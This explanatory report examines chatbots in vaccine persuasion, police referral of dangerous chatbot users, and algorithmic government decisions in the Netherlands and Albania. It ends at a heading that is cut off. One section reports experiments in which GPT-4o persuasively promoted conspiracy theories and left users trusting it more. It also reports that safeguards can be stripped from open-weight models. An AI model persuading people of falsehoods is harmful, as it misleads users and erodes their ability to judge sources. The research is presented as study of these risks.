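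A chatbot of any design can refer parents to their own doctor. Pediatricians are by far parents' most trusted source on vaccines, according to a KFF and *Washington Post* poll cited by Axios, and many of them kept to the old vaccine schedule when the CDC changed it. Doctors are not a perfect check, since 10% of primary care doctors in a study published in 2022 did not agree that vaccines are safe.

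## Chatbots compared with official material in vaccine persuasion

A health agency's messages may stop persuading people who distrust it, and some researchers hope that chatbots could persuade them instead. In the most careful trial so far, parents who talked to a chatbot for three minutes became no more willing to vaccinate their children than parents who read a government web page for three minutes. Chatbots did better in a trial in Kenya and Nigeria, but they were compared with weaker alternatives. Both trials tested chatbots directly. However, the operators had already chosen the conclusion, so the results don't address how to decide which sources a chatbot should follow.

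### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The hope comes largely from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and to rate their belief from 0 to 100. The language model GPT-4 Turbo received their answers and argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

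Among 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories, belief fell by about 20%. Compared with the control group, it fell by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second. A follow-up two months after the first experiment found no rebound. The conversations also reduced belief in theories that accuse institutions directly, by 10.6 points for fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 points for COVID-19. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues have since applied the method to antisemitic theories in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, and Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) to theories about current events in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*.

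In the 2024 experiments, only trust in AI and trust in institutions consistently changed the chatbot's effect when personal characteristics were tested together in one regression. People with more of either changed their minds more. Model-based estimates for people with minimal trust in AI still showed falls of 6.7 to 13.6 points, and no subgroup moved the wrong way on average. Distrust therefore weakened the chatbot's effect without reversing it, much as it did with fact-checkers' labels.

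Chatbots also lose some of their effect on distrustful people. They could still be the best choice for this group if official material loses even more, but the experiments could not test this because no participants read official material.

### The messenger and the evidence

A chatbot might persuade distrustful people because they see it as a neutral outsider, or because it can answer each person's objections with facts. If its perceived neutrality is what persuades them, the advantage will disappear wherever people come to distrust AI. A good leaflet might have much of the same effect if the facts are what persuade them.

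In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, though both groups were talking to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and other unfounded beliefs by about 5, and the label made no detectable difference. Some participants realized that the "expert" was an AI, but excluding them did not change the result. This supports the second explanation.

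*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that labelling a chatbot as an AI or a person did affect how much it reduced belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought it was a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, especially on health, but the study did not track attitudes over time.

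The lower figure is the realistic one for a health agency, because an honest agency would tell people they were talking to a machine, and EU law now generally requires this disclosure. Neither experiment found that people were more open to an argument because it came from an AI.

### The trial on HPV vaccination

Human papillomavirus (HPV) is a common sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical, throat and other cancers. The vaccine prevents about 90% of HPV-linked cancers, but only around 60% of American adolescents are up to date with it. For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025), Sehgal, Rai and colleagues recruited 1,297 parents online (825 in the United States, 431 in the United Kingdom and 41 in Canada). Each had a child aged 11 or 12 to 17 who, as far as the parent knew, had not had the vaccine. The published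 version, *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2026), dates the trial to March to May 2025, before the CDC rewrote its page on autism.

Parents first rated how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within a year, from 0 to 100. The average was 27. About a week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups of 324 or 325:

- no message
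- about 600 words of official material from their own country's health agency, on screen for at least three minutes
- at least three minutes with GPT-4o in its default style, often with long paragraphs and bullet points
- at least three minutes with GPT-4o in a conversational style, with no more than three sentences per message

The researchers told both chatbots to persuade the parent and gave them the parent's main reason for not vaccinating. The table shows, in points out of 100, how much more likely parents in each group were to say they would vaccinate than parents who saw no message, with Cohen's *d* in brackets.

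| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official material | 13.5 (0.53) | 6.1 (0.18) | 5.9 (0.17) |
| Default chatbot | 12.1 (0.48) | 3.3 (0.10, not significant) | 3.7 (0.11, not significant) |
| Conversational chatbot | 8.4 (0.33) | 3.8 (0.11) | 3.0 (0.09, not significant) |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by a measure of how much individuals vary, so studies that use different scales can be compared. Here that measure was the variation left after adjusting for each parent's first answer. It was about 25 points immediately after the session, so a difference of 13.5 points gives a *d* of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average parent who read the official material scored higher at that point than about 70% of the parents who saw no message, after the same adjustment. By day 45 the remaining variation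 had grown to about 35 points, so *d* fell by two thirds while the difference in points fell by a little over half.

Immediately after the session, the default chatbot did about as well as the official material, and the conversational chatbot did significantly worse. At 45 days, only the official material still had a significant effect, and Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) quotes the senior author as saying that the official material's effect lasted longer. The data don't establish that, because its lead over the chatbots was 2 to 3 points, which could easily be chance, and the default chatbot's effect only just missed significance. A safer reading is that the chatbots offered no advantage at any point.

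None of the messages produced a detectable rise in vaccinations. By day 45, parents reported 82 vaccinated children across all four groups. The odds of vaccination were 1.57 times as high with the official material as with no message, and 1.72 times as high with the default chatbot, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. The trial also had only 324 parents per group instead of the planned 431. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior*, a review of the wider literature, found that efforts to make health authorities seem more trustworthy barely change behaviour, even when trust rises. This is a reason not to expect greater trust alone to raise vaccination much.

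In the two chatbot groups, 72 parents (11%) opened the session but never gave a final answer, compared with 9 (3%) in the official-material group. Parents with missing answers were slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general. The higher dropout in the chatbot groups is a small case of displacement, and if the parents who left were unmoved, the chatbots' real effect was smaller than the table shows.

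### Results by trust

Sehgal and colleagues asked parents how much they trusted public health agencies, and the average was 3.1 out of 5. They tested whether the effects varied with 13 characteristics of the parents, but trust in health agencies was not one of them. The effects did not vary significantly with trust in AI, political views or whether the parent had been vaccinated against COVID-19. The last two are probably related to trust in health agencies but are poor substitutes for it.

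The missing comparison could change the conclusion. Suppose the official material raised intentions by 20 points among parents who trust the agency and 7 points among the rest (invented figures). If half of parents trust it, the average is 13.5, as in the trial. If the default chatbot raised intentions by 12.1 points regardless of trust, it would be the better choice wherever fewer than 39% of parents trusted the agency. But the conspiracy experiments suggest that chatbots are also less effective with distrustful people. If the chatbot's effect were 15 points among trusting parents and 9.3 among the rest, the threshold would fall to about 32%.

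The trial would probably have missed a difference of this size. In the second version of the example, the official material leads by 5 points among trusting parents and trails by 2.3 among the others, a difference of 7.3 points. Judging by its margins of error, the trial could reliably have detected only a difference of about 13 points or more. The data are public, so anyone can run the comparison, but a firm answer would require several times as many parents.

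### The trial in Kenya and Nigeria

The best evidence for chatbots comes from a study of Facebook users in Kenya and Nigeria who had not been vaccinated against COVID-19. According to a co-author's account for the Center for Global Development, the researchers tested several replies to each common concern and built the most effective ones into a chatbot. They then compared it with a chatbot that delivered fixed messages in the style of public service announcements. The one that answered people's concerns raised willingness and intention to get vaccinated more, especially among those who were most hesitant at the start.

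The Conversation's *AI chatbots can boost public health in Africa* (2025), by researchers who reviewed 54 studies of language technology in African public health, reports that intention and willingness to get vaccinated rose 4% to 5%. More than 22,000 people used the chatbot, which was available only in English. Before launch, the team held focus groups to learn what worried people in the two countries. The trial measured what people said they would do but did not verify whether they were vaccinated.

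People wrote and tested this chatbot's replies in advance. The trial shows that answering someone's concern can work better than making an announcement, but a nurse or a well-organised web page could also answer concerns. The trial did not compare a machine with an institution, because both versions were chatbots.

Hesitancy is also different from distrust. In the HPV trial, parents rated side effects as a more important reason for not vaccinating (70 out of 100) than not believing in vaccines (32), and many said their child was not sexually active (65). A parent with these worries may trust the health agency completely but not have read its answer. If the most hesitant people in Kenya and Nigeria mainly lacked answers, the trial is better evidence about the effect of information than about people who think the health ministry is lying.

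### Why the results differ

The official material in Sehgal and colleagues' study was harder for a chatbot to outperform. It explained what the virus does, how well the vaccine works and how long researchers have monitored its safety, in language suited to pupils of about 11 to 15. Fixed announcements probably explained less. A chatbot has more to add when the existing material is poor, which is a reason to improve the material first. Improving it also costs less, and doctors can check every word before anyone reads it.

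Chatbots have an easier test when the comparison group receives no material. Sehgal and colleagues cite a Chinese trial in which parents with two weeks' access to a chatbot were much more likely than parents given nothing to vaccinate their daughters against HPV or book an appointment. Longer contact may also make chatbots more persuasive. The conspiracy conversations lasted nearly three times as long as the three-minute minimum in Sehgal and colleagues' own HPV trial. In an American trial, a GPT-4 chatbot outperformed a CDC brochure on HPV, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot.

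Time and hesitancy don't explain everything, however. Medical Xpress (2023) reports a trial in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore with more than 2,000 older people and guardians of children, all unvaccinated or late for their COVID-19 vaccinations. Using a vaccine chatbot for a week did not increase their confidence overall. By contrast, *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (Brand and Stafford, 2022) found that a short chatbot conversation improved attitudes among hesitant people in Britain. An earlier French study had reported a similar effect.

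The HPV trial may overstate the effect of the official material because it required parents to spend three minutes on it. Outside the trial, many would close the page sooner or never open it. The default chatbot achieved about 90% of the official material's immediate effect, so it would have a larger total effect if it reached 12% more parents. Parents who finished the chatbot session chose to spend about 70 seconds longer on it than others spent on the official page. But more parents abandoned the chatbots than the official material, and the trial could not measure how many would have started a conversation unprompted.

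Chatbots that people find themselves may also be harder to follow than the one in the trial, which was instructed to use simple language. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026) put 11 vaccine myths to three ordinary chatbots, first as a question and then as a confident assertion. All 66 answers refuted the myth. Reis, Bayer and colleagues work for the vaccine maker Pfizer, but two medical experts judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The answers to confident assertions were the hardest to read, at roughly the level of a university graduate. People who firmly believe a myth, whom a chatbot most needs to persuade, would therefore get the least readable answers.

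The chatbots in the HPV trial also relied partly on institutions. In one sample conversation, the default chatbot told a parent that the CDC and the WHO consider the vaccine safe. Conversations that pointed parents to trusted experts and evidence tended to end with higher intentions to vaccinate, while those that relied on personal empathy tended to end with lower ones. This is only a correlation, since the parents' replies shaped the conversations. But it fits the conspiracy experiments, in which people who trusted institutions more were easier to persuade. An AI that argues from official evidence still depends partly on people's trust in officials.

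### The same skill used for falsehoods

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. With the safeguards removed from GPT-4o, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o, which was used in the HPV trial, was almost as willing and as effective, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9.

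People rated the model that misled them as more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more than that of people who heard the truth. In the first experiment, trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who were misled and by 0.37 among those who heard the truth. A health agency therefore could not tell a good chatbot from a dangerous one by measuring whether users came to trust it.

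Safeguards inside the model helped a great deal. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. The fall in belief shrank only from 12.9 points to 11.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Another model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. Like making a chatbot less flattering, these protections work whether or not the user trusts anyone. But they depend on the operator, and someone who wants to spread a falsehood can leave out the instruction or strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

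Correction also worked in the first experiment, where belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level after a second conversation in which the model rebutted its own false claims. The same researchers who had misled participants offered the correction to all of them. Outside the experiment, a distrustful person who finds a chatbot that confirms a suspicion about vaccines would have to accept a correction from someone else.

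## Reporting dangerous chatbot users to the police

Some developers alert the police when a chatbot user seems likely to hurt someone. Distrust could weaken this safeguard, because people who fear the police may stop typing the statements that the company needs to see. The published rules and the best-known case concern AI directly, but the evidence that reporting makes people confide less comes from emergency calls, web searches and therapy, and applies to chatbots only by analogy.

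### The published rules

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure as of 28 April. Automated systems scan conversations and users' behaviour for signs of violence. Trained staff read what the systems flag, together with the surrounding conversation, and can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. When conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

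OpenAI handles self-harm differently. ChatGPT offers local crisis lines, suggests contacting a professional or someone the user trusts and, in the most serious cases, tells the user to seek emergency help. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress without sharing the conversation. In April it also planned to let adults name a trusted contact, who would be alerted if the user seemed to need support. The company had said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. A month later its chief executive, Sam Altman, made an exception for suicidal teenagers in imminent danger whose parents the company could not reach.

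Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also shows crisis resources to users at risk of suicide and reports some threats against others. But according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), its policies state what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly or at what threshold. Brinsa draws on news reports of two cases. In August 2026 a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and meant to kill Anthropic's chief executive. The company told the San Francisco police four days later. He said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. About six weeks later a Florida woman told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office and then that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

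Companies already report child exploitation on a far larger scale. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for these cases in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. But an abusive image is illegal in itself, and software can often match it to a known file. A threat in a chat may be a plan, a joke, a piece of fiction or a diary entry, so reviewers have to guess what the person will do.

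### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself, according to the Canadian police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Five of the dead were school pupils.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. After an automated system detected the account, staff considered both banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but didn't refer it because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral. The Decoder reports that the user had described gun violence scenarios over several days, and that about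 a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police before management decided against it.

After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the authorities had published her name. Until then, it had lost track of someone it had considered dangerous enough to ban.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The RCMP is Canada's national police force. The claim is plausible, but nobody can observe what officers would have done with the tip or whether their response would have lasted eight months. Mother Jones has published what it describes as the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which raised the question of whether the chatbot coached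 her. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. If the conversations are genuine, calling the police would have dealt with only part of the problem, because the model should also have refused to help.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI had begun loosening its criteria some months before the letter. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to refer the case, and that it would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

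OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no breakdown by country, no count of arrests and no earlier figure for comparison. One of the two cases OpenAI offered as support was a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, and the man spent 54 days in custody. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over his messages but not the chatbot's replies. He left custody on 13 August, so he must have been arrested in June, before the quarter the figure covers.

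In late October OpenAI added a milder response. ChatGPT will be able to end chats with people who seem fixated on violence, and the company may pause their accounts after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). OpenAI has also promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

Canadian law has not changed yet. The government's proposal, Bill C-34, was still in committee hearings at the start of December (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*). The minister responsible cited Tumbler Ridge when defending the bill (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expressed an intention to hurt themselves or others, and direct them to a service where they could immediately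 reach a human being (Government of Canada, *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*). A new regulator would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP. Chatbot companies would also have to be open about their reporting thresholds (Digital Watch, *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*).

This approach puts human support first and leaves the threshold for reporting users to the police to guidance. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, takes a similar position. It cautions against putting reporting first because of concerns about privacy and Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

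### Emergency calls after police violence

The best-known evidence that distrust of the police makes people withhold information comes from emergency (911) calls in Milwaukee. Off-duty police officers there beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, in 2004, and a newspaper exposed the case in February 2005. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) estimated that residents made about 22,200 fewer calls over the next year or so than expected from earlier trends, with more than half of the drop in Black neighbourhoods.

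In *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, Zoorob (2020) found that the reported fall in 911 calls depended on one outlying week, the last in the data. Without it, the fall was no longer statistically significant, and the raw number of calls looked stable around the date of the story. Desmond and colleagues defended their finding in a reply the same year. This dispute makes the finding weak support for a policy on chatbots.

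*Police Violence Reduces Civilian Cooperation and Engagement with Law Enforcement* (Ang and colleagues, 2021) is a later and stronger study. The number of calls depends on the amount of crime as well as on people's willingness to report it, so Ang and colleagues divided police-related calls by the number of gunshots that acoustic sensors detected in eight American cities. This ratio dropped sharply after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. It fell in both white and non-white neighbourhoods, stayed low for months and hardly recovered when a court convicted the officer. Gunfire also surged in 2020, which would lower the ratio even if trust had not changed, but the number of calls fell too.

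Distrust of the police could matter more for chatbot users than for witnesses who call 911, because users reveal their own thoughts rather than someone else's crime and so have more to lose. But it could also matter less, because users don't have to decide to contact the police and may not be thinking about them while typing.

### Reading, searching and confiding under surveillance

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency collected. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tracked Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. After the disclosures, people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, they also searched less for terms that others had rated as personally sensitive. Penney (2016),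 in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics dropped immediately and then kept declining.

These studies measured what people did, but only in brief searches and reading, not in long personal conversations. Interest in terrorism can also change for reasons unrelated to privacy. The drop in personally sensitive searches is the most relevant result for a chatbot, because the people searching had little reason to expect a visit from the American police and still became more cautious.

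Therapy is a closer analogy. After a California court ruled in the 1970s that therapists have a duty to protect people their patients threaten, many states passed laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared states that adopted such laws at different times and estimated that mandatory warnings raised homicides by 5%. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts or avoided treatment, and therapists may have avoided violent patients. Many other factors affect state homicide rates, so the estimate is far from conclusive. But it measures the effect on homicides directly, and it suggests that a duty to report could cause more deaths than it prevents.

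In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had participants talk to a virtual interviewer, telling some that it was automated and others that a human was operating it. Participants who believed it was automated were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves and showed sadness more openly. The experiment had nothing to do with the police, but staff review of chats gives users a reason to think a person may read what they write.

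None of this research followed chatbot users as they learned about police referral. Futurism reports angry objections to OpenAI's 2025 rules, including the fear that someone could impersonate an enemy and type threats to send the police to the enemy's home. Neilson, in *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues that Canadians would rationally act as though someone were monitoring their AI conversations. This is a prediction, and Neilson works for a legal advocacy group that opposes the bill.

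Fear of being reported to the police could also push users to open-weight models, which no company monitors. The most determined attackers have the strongest motive to switch. But some dangerous people take no precautions. Van Rootselaar opened a second account with the company that had banned her, and the man who threatened Anthropic's chief executive did so in Anthropic's own product. It is unknown how many others take precautions.

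Ending police referrals would not remove every reason for users to be afraid, because governments also request their data. According to OpenAI's transparency figures, it received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files in the first half of 2026. OpenAI made more referrals than that on its own initiative in the following three months.

### Comparing the alternatives

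Police referral could save some lives and cost others, and an invented example shows how the balance might depend on trust. Suppose that referral prevents three killings a year among a chatbot's users. Suppose too that 1,000 suicidal people confide in the chatbot each year, and that doing so saves 20 of them by steering them towards help. If 30% of those who distrust the police stop confiding because of referrals, and nobody else does, the lives lost are

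20 × 0.30 × *d* = 6*d*,

where *d* is the share who distrust the police. Referral saves more lives than it costs when *d* is below 50%. If only 10% of distrustful people stop, the loss is at most two lives and referral is better at every level of trust. If each attack it prevents would have killed two people, even the 30% figure makes referral worse at no level of trust. So distrust could change which policy is safest, but only if a large share of people withdraw, and no study has measured that share.

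A higher threshold would reduce the number of frightened users and mistaken police visits. For example, suppose reviewers look at 1,000 flagged accounts, five of which belong to people who will attack someone. A strict rule might refer 10 accounts and catch two of the attackers, while a looser rule refers 100 and catches four. The looser rule stops two more attackers but sends the police to 88 more people who would have hurt nobody. That may be worth it where officers handle such visits calmly, but may not be where they are violent or arrest people for jokes. OpenAI's old threshold was the stricter kind, and the company did not report Van Rootselaar under it.

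Referring people to health services, such as a crisis line, depends less on their trust in the police. But a crisis line can't take away a gun, and someone who plans to kill may never call one. Some crisis lines also contact the police when a caller is in immediate danger, so a person who distrusts the police may see little difference between the two. Referral suits self-harm better than threats against other people, and it depends on trust in health services, which can also fall.

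Alerting a contact chosen by the user avoids institutions almost entirely, which makes it attractive for people who distrust all of them. This works only for users who name someone in advance, and a person planning an attack has no reason to. The contact may also be in danger. In the Brazilian case, the alleged target was the user's son, so an alert to a relative might have saved the boy or provoked the father.

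Different options work best for different people, so a company can combine them. It could reasonably call the police only for credible threats to others, and use health services and contacts chosen by the user for self-harm. OpenAI's rules come close to this, but they depend on suicidal users knowing that the distinction exists and trusting the company to keep to it. Using the same scanning system for another purpose, such as immigration enforcement, could destroy that trust, much as the CIA's use of a vaccination campaign for spying made parents in Pakistan less willing to vaccinate their children.

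How the police behave is a better guide to when to refer users than falling trust in politicians, since trust in the police has mostly risen in democracies. Reporting users could protect a child in one country but expose a dissident or a gay teenager to persecution in another, even if most people there say they trust the police. OpenAI doesn't explain in its published criteria whether it considers how the police behave in each country, and its total of 200 referrals doesn't show where the reports went.

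## Government decisions by algorithm in the Netherlands and Albania

Governments also use algorithms to decide who gets a benefit or wins a contract, and people who distrust the result cannot switch to another provider. Dutch officials relied on a risk score without knowing the reasons for it, and the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters. Albania's prime minister appointed an AI "minister" to end corruption, and prosecutors later accused the heads of the agency that built it of rigging tenders. Both cases are direct evidence about government algorithms, but the two countries differ in wealth, law and much else, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of trust.

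### Trust and corruption in the two countries

The Dutch are generally far more trusting than Albanians. In the joint European Values Study and World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022, more than half of Dutch respondents agreed that most people can be trusted, compared with about 3% of Albanians. Albania also had the lowest trust in scientists of the 68 countries that Cologna and colleagues surveyed. The Netherlands scored 78 out of 100 and Albania 42 on Transparency International's 2024 Corruption Perceptions Index, which combines the views of experts and business people.

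None of these figures measures trust in government, on which the two countries may differ less. In the OECD's 2023 survey, which did not cover Albania, Dutch trust in the national government was only a little above the average for member countries. National averages are also a poor guide to trust among the families whom the Dutch tax authority accused, many of whom had a migrant background.

### How the Dutch tax authority scored families

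Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and hours of care, and settles the difference later. In 2013 reporters revealed that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits, and politicians demanded tougher checks. The office began using a risk classification model the same year.

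The model learned from past applications that officials had found correct or incorrect, then gave each new application a risk score. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no explanation of why the model had scored an application as risky. Each review involved a person, as many safeguards for government AI require, but that person could not judge whether the reasons for the score were good.

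One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million the following year.

If officials check foreigners more often, nationality can look like a sign of risk even when it isn't. Suppose that 10,000 Dutch citizens and 10,000 foreigners apply, and 10% of each group make a mistake on the form. If officials check 5% of the citizens and 20% of the foreigners, they will find 50 mistakes among the citizens and 200 among the foreigners. A model that learns from the number of mistakes found in each group will rate foreigners as four times as risky, so officials will check them even more. It is unclear how much this feedback affected the Dutch scores. The Dutch model also learned to spot incorrect forms, which are much more common than fraud.

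A high score only started a review, and much of the harm came from the office's later decisions. Under a rule that critics called "all or nothing", a parent who lacked proof of payment for even a small part of the childcare bill had to repay the whole year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The office also refused normal repayment plans to parents it judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

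The OECD overstates the algorithm's role when it attributes the wrongful accusations against 26,000 families to it. Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them, regardless of the parents' scores. The Dutch government has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims, counting all causes. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but parents whom officials picked for other reasons would still have faced the same repayment demands.

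### Whether trust delayed the correction

Parents were objecting and going to court years before the scandal became national news, which suggests that public trust in the authorities was not what delayed the correction. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the benefits office, advised it to compensate a group of parents whose payments it had stopped. The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, made a similar recommendation that August in a report on more than 200 families. The office did not act on either.

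The news organisations Trouw and RTL Nieuws and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten pursued the case from 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, officials, parliament itself and the courts. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. Rutte's party won the most seats again two months later, so the scandal did not lose the party its voters' support, although the election took place during the pandemic.

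The courts were a larger obstacle than a lack of complaints. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing rule. It later acknowledged that it had kept to this reading of the law for too long. If *c* is the share of wrong decisions that people contest and *s* is the share of those challenges that succeed, the share corrected is

*c* × *s*.

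Suppose the office makes 1,000 wrong decisions, and parents would contest 10% of them if they trusted it and 30% if they didn't. If courts uphold the office in 98% of cases, trusting parents get 2 decisions corrected and distrustful parents get 6. If 60% of challenges succeed, the numbers rise to 60 and 180. Distrust therefore leads to only 4 more corrections when almost every appeal fails, but 120 more when most succeed.

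Excessive trust among judges and officials, rather than the public, may still have contributed. The OECD compares government AI with the British Post Office scandal, in which hundreds of sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted because of faulty accounting software. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the sub-postmasters could not see the system's records. Both the Dutch and British cases depended on the people reviewing the decisions giving the institution the benefit of the doubt, not on the public having unusual faith in a computer.

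Dutch policy also rested on the state's distrust of its citizens. The tough checks after 2013 were based on the assumption that many claimants were cheating, and the all-or-nothing rule treated a mistake much like fraud. Surveys of public trust don't measure this distrust, which can exist even when people trust their government.

The benefits office stopped using the model in 2020, and the government promised each recognised parent at least €30,000. The government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022, and the Data Protection Authority set up a unit to coordinate their supervision in 2023. Other agencies made slow progress, and not all of them examined their own software even after the childcare scandal brought down a government. When the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022, six failed its basic requirements. The student finance agency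 kept using a system to select students for fraud checks until 2023. The education minister apologised in 2024, after an investigation found that the system had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background.

### Albania's AI minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, Albania's public services portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister and promised that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible".

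A week later an avatar of a woman in traditional dress addressed parliament for three minutes. Fortune (2025) reports that opposition members thought the programme was a way for the government to hide corruption. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, has sued for €1 million. She says she agreed to let the portal's chatbot use them for a year, and that nobody told her they would be used for a minister. The government rejects her claim (Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

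Diella holds no legal office. According to the German broadcaster DW, the presidential decree appointing the cabinet did not list it, and instead made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning". In practice, the prime minister controls the system he presents as a check on his government's spending. This arrangement does give the public someone to hold responsible. A critic quoted in Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* objected that politicians take responsibility for decisions, while presenting a machine as perfect implies that nobody can go against it.

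There is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tender. Shehu found in February 2026 that it was still technically a chatbot. The Albanian government's announcements are consistent with this. In Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj gives the following autumn as the target for bringing AI into procurement. In November 2026, more than a year after Diella's appointment, Rama said that work on a new electronic procurement system was about to start and that Diella was "being prepared" to help with every step. The summary of his speech in Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* adds that humans will still make the decisions.

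Rama's plan gives Diella two jobs. The first is to assemble a virtual file for each bidder from more than 40 public registers, replacing the certificates that companies now collect from several offices. This could reduce petty bribery, because fewer officials could delay a document, and it would help even companies that distrust the government. The second is to supervise the technical specifications, the maximum price and the assessment of bids. Someone can use these steps to steer a large contract to a chosen company, so bidders would need some way to check what Diella did.

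### The investigation of the agency behind Diella

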